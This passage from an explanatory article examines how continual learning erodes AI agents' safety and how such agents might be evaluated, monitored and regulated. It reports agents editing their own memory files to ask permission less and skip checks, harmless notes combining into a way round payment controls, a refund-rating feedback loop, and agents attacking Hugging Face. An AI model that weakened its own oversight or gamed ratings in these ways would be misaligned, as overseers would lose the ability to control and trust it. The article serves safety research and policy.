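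Changing the weights reduced safety more gradually. When Shao and colleagues had models train themselves on practice problems the models had invented, the decline was spread over 200 training steps. A developer who tested often would have had more warning.

A coding agent also became less safe when only the way its work was organized changed. A program tried different ways of organizing the agent and settled on having it make three attempts and pick the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The step that picked the best attempt tended to select detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

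Simple remedies helped only partly. When the researchers told the first coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's score on a safety test from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its score before it trained itself.

Notes may have their effect because any long text distracts a model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents learn from harmless web tasks, then gave them harmful ones. For comparison, they replaced the agents' stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that each agent carried out.

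| Model | Before learning | With its experience | With other text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |

Length made little difference, so the content of the notes must have made the agents less safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stored experience mostly describes how to get things done, with many examples of carrying on and almost none of stopping. Retrieving more notes at once made agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. All seven models in the study became less safe, and none returned to its original level of safety as learning continued. When the researchers added examples of refusals to the memory, the agent complied with fewer harmful requests but completed fewer harmless tasks.

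These agents weren't very safe to begin with, and not all of them got worse. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored agents on qualities such as safety, privacy and truthfulness as they built up memories of harmless work. With GPT-5.2, the score of an agent using one memory system fell from 75.8 to 58.1 percent after tool-use tasks, while the score of an agent using another rose from 71.4 to 78.2 percent after science questions. The design of the memory matters too. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless personal memories made agents more likely to help with most kinds of harmful request, but that the effect was smallest in a system that stored abstract summaries rather than detailed episodes.

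In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to everyday office use. They simulated routine conversations with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps its memory and standing instructions in text files. They looked for edits to those files that would make the agent ask permission less often, use more powerful tools or skip checks. They rated each file from 0 to 3 on each of these three changes, averaged the ratings, and multiplied the average by 1, 2 or 3 according to the file's importance. The conversation's harm score was the total for all the files. The worst possible edit to the main memory file would add 9 points.

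Routine conversations averaged between 3.9 and 6.7, depending on the model. With GPT-5.4, the average was 5.5, compared with 6.0 for the most effective of four versions in which the researchers planted a malicious instruction. The agent did most of the damage to its own files without an attacker's help, usually by turning a passing request into a permanent rule. If a manager in a meeting tells our bookkeeping agent to "just pay it" three Fridays in a row, it might record that the manager prefers to pay without confirmation.

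The harm score measures the content of the files, and the researchers didn't test whether the agents later did anything harmful. People who reviewed a sample of the edits considered many of the flagged ones minor. AI wrote the main set of conversations, and conversations based on real users' chats produced lower scores, though still well above zero.

Xu and colleagues also tested a defense in which other AI models review every change to the files after a conversation and undo the risky ones. The strongest version reduced the harm score almost to zero and cost less than half a cent per conversation. But it rejected 49 to 61 percent of harmless edits, which would leave an agent unable to learn much of its job. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits. That might work for a few edits a week, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading.

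Reviewing edits one at a time can also miss a dangerous combination. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes research in which individually harmless experiences became harmful when an agent used them together. Our bookkeeping agent might correctly note that payments under $5,000 need no second signature, that a certain supplier accepts payment in installments, and that the auditor samples only large payments. A reviewer would have no reason to reject any one of these notes, but together they show how to get around the firm's controls.

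### Testing where learning could lead

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose testing the paths that a system might take as it learns. They describe a system by its state, *z*, which includes its weights, memories and anything else that affects its behavior. When it receives a request *x*, it produces a response drawn from the probabilities

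*p*(· | *z*, *x*)

A fixed model always starts from the same *z*, so we can learn a lot about how it will behave by testing it on a good sample of requests. In a learning system, *z* depends on everything that has happened to the system, so two copies that were identical at release can respond differently to the same request a month later.

The evaluation would begin in a sandbox, a closed environment where the system can do no damage. Evaluators would give many copies of the system different histories, each covering many sessions. They would script some histories, including some that contain deliberate attacks. In others, simulated users would react to what the system did, or the system would choose its own next task. Each copy would receive feedback and learn from it as it would after release. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning, test what each copy could do and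 tended to do, and then let the learning continue.

The records would show which kinds of behavior the system can develop and how often ordinary use leads to each. Evaluators would also use them to train a predictive monitor, a program that uses a system's current state and likely next inputs to forecast how its behavior will change. After release, the monitor could warn that a particular copy was heading toward unsafe behavior or becoming hard to predict. The developer could then pause its learning or return it to an earlier state.

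One simulated firm for our bookkeeping agent might have a strict accountant, another a manager who hates being asked for approval, and a third a supplier who sends false invoices. Suppose evaluators simulate 200 firms for a year each and pause every month to run the tests. They would need 2,400 rounds of testing, compared with one for a fixed model, and enough computing power to simulate 200 years of office work. They would also have to start again whenever the developer changed the underlying model or the way it learned.

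Even that might miss a rare problem. If one history in a thousand makes the agent unsafe, 200 simulated firms have only an 18 percent chance of including one (1 − 0.999^200). To have a 95 percent chance, evaluators would need about 3,000 firms and 36,000 rounds of testing. In a fleet of a million agents that learn separately, the same problem would affect about a thousand. Simulated histories may also be unrealistic. As *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out, months of real work contain long chains of cause and effect that are hard to invent.

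Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two deeper obstacles. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. If the difference between two agents doubled every week, a difference of 0.1 percent would exceed 100 percent after ten weeks. Measuring an agent's state twice as precisely would extend the forecast by only one week. The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behavior and settle into one that never appeared in the sandbox. The refund experiment suggests how this could happen. Once an agent believes that refunds earn high ratings, it gives more refunds and receives more high ratings, which strengthens the belief. This cycle might never start in a sandbox where no customer made an unreasonable claim.

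Testers can prove that either problem exists by finding a single bad history, but they can't rule it out however many good ones they find. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the size of these obstacles as a question for experiments, starting with today's agents. They also want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to test. For example, a system could stop learning after a certain amount of experience until someone had tested it again. Developers would have to accept slower learning, and so far nothing requires them to do so.

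### Bounded, readable and shared changes

When a company trains a model before release, it can choose the training material carefully. An agent that learns at work in effect goes through another round of training, aimed at doing well at whatever job it has. The LessWrong series compares this to people who become less honest about their time when their employer rewards billable hours. Whether anyone would notice such a change depends heavily on how tightly the agent's learning is bounded, how easily people can read it, and how widely agents share it.

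Learning is bounded if the agent can't drift arbitrarily far from the version that passed its tests. Those tests then remain roughly informative. The Oxford article suggests making this a requirement, with automatic retesting when a model moves too far. A developer could write the limit as

*D*(π_now ‖ π_tested) ≤ ε

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in self-distillation, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The difficulty is that *D* would normally be an average over many requests. If an agent behaved exactly as before except on one request in 100,000, the average might hardly change, even if that request was to transfer the firm's savings.

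If people can read what an agent has learned, they can look for problems directly. An auditor could search our bookkeeping agent's notes for anything about approvals, but if the learning had changed the agent's weights, the auditor would have to infer what it had learned from its behavior. Readable notes aren't always easy to judge. In OpenClaw's files, for example, the risky edits looked like ordinary preferences. But notes are much easier to correct than weights, because nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights.

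Shared learning can spread a fault from one firm to a whole fleet. The greatest worry in the LessWrong series is memories that many instances share and nobody can read. But sharing also makes testing easier, because a developer can examine one shared model much more thoroughly than a million private ones.

The series describes some ways continual learning could make AI safer. If an agent's memories were readable, a monitor could see what the agent knows and what it has concluded from earlier work, whereas at present it mostly sees what the agent is thinking and doing at that moment. Developers might also correct faults sooner. If an agent misbehaved in a situation nobody had foreseen, they could train it to handle that situation, which might work better than adding another line to its instructions. However, it is unclear whether a method that teaches skills well would teach values equally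 well.

An agent that remembered its past actions in detail could also explain them better, if it was honest. One commenter on the series suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may be harder to fake than what it says, and so may reveal more about its values.

### Whether learning would appear in public first

Patel expected the public to see a broken early version of continual learning long before a good one. The LessWrong series considers AI companies somewhat unlikely to give the public agents with the most powerful kind, where the learning is unbounded and unreadable, because the risks are so obvious. Instead, a company might keep such an agent for its own staff and a few trusted partners. It would release a snapshot, a fixed copy of the agent as it was on a certain day, as often as it could complete its safety tests.

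This arrangement would be safer for customers, because they would always get a tested model. But outsiders would see only a series of ordinary releases, each somewhat better than the last. They would have to rely on the company's staff to detect a problem in the learner itself, perhaps for as long as the four months that Anthropic kept Mythos internal.

Companies don't always watch their internal systems more closely than their products. OpenAI, for example, wasn't running its reasoning monitor on the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Internal agents may also do more consequential work. The series suggests that notes and other bounded learning could be enough for most office jobs, while the hardest research, such as work on mathematics or cancer, might need unbounded changes to the weights.

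Competition could push the strongest learners into public use anyway. According to the series, open-source developers will probably release unbounded learners once the methods are widely known. If these were much better than bounded ones, other companies might feel they had to release them too. A company that wants its model to learn from customers' work also has a reason to release it. The series leaves open which of these pressures will win.

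If their forecast is right, the public will get a lot of experience with agents that keep notes and very little with agents that rewrite their own weights. The case for gradual change assumes that early failures resemble later ones. People would learn something about memory from a bookkeeping agent with a bad note about approvals, but that might not prepare them well for a model whose new weights had altered which payments it treats as proper, a change nobody could read.

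### Rules for products that change after approval

The Oxford article argues that current AI rules assume a clear line between developing a system and deploying it. That is broadly true, but medical regulators have dealt with changing software for years, and the EU AI Act has a provision for systems that continue to learn.

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 final guidance on these plans for AI software, a plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer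 can make those changes without a new application.

Suppose a program looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from new kinds of scanner, as long as its accuracy on test images stays above a set level. The plan wouldn't allow the program to start diagnosing cancer, because that would be a new use.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as ones that screen job applicants. These have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and pass it again after any "substantial modification." Under Article 43, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to limit the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence what it learns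 next. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Both sets of rules work best when a company can say beforehand what its system will learn. That is realistic for an X-ray program but much harder for a general-purpose agent, because what it learns depends on the work it is given. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a proposal to keep running standard tests on medical devices as they learn, but they consider it infeasible to test every step thoroughly when a general system learns separately from each user.

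A partial version could still be useful. A plan for our bookkeeping agent could let it learn account codes, suppliers' closing dates and report formats on its own, but require a person to approve any change to payment limits or bank details. The Oxford article also proposes that developers keep detailed logs of what a model learns after release. If the agent later misdirected a payment, a log could help investigators tell whether the cause was its original training or something it learned at the firm.

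Neither law requires such a plan for a bookkeeping agent today. The FDA's rules cover medical devices, and ordinary bookkeeping isn't among the high-risk uses the AI Act lists. A laboratory using a learning agent only for its own AI research wouldn't need either kind of approval.
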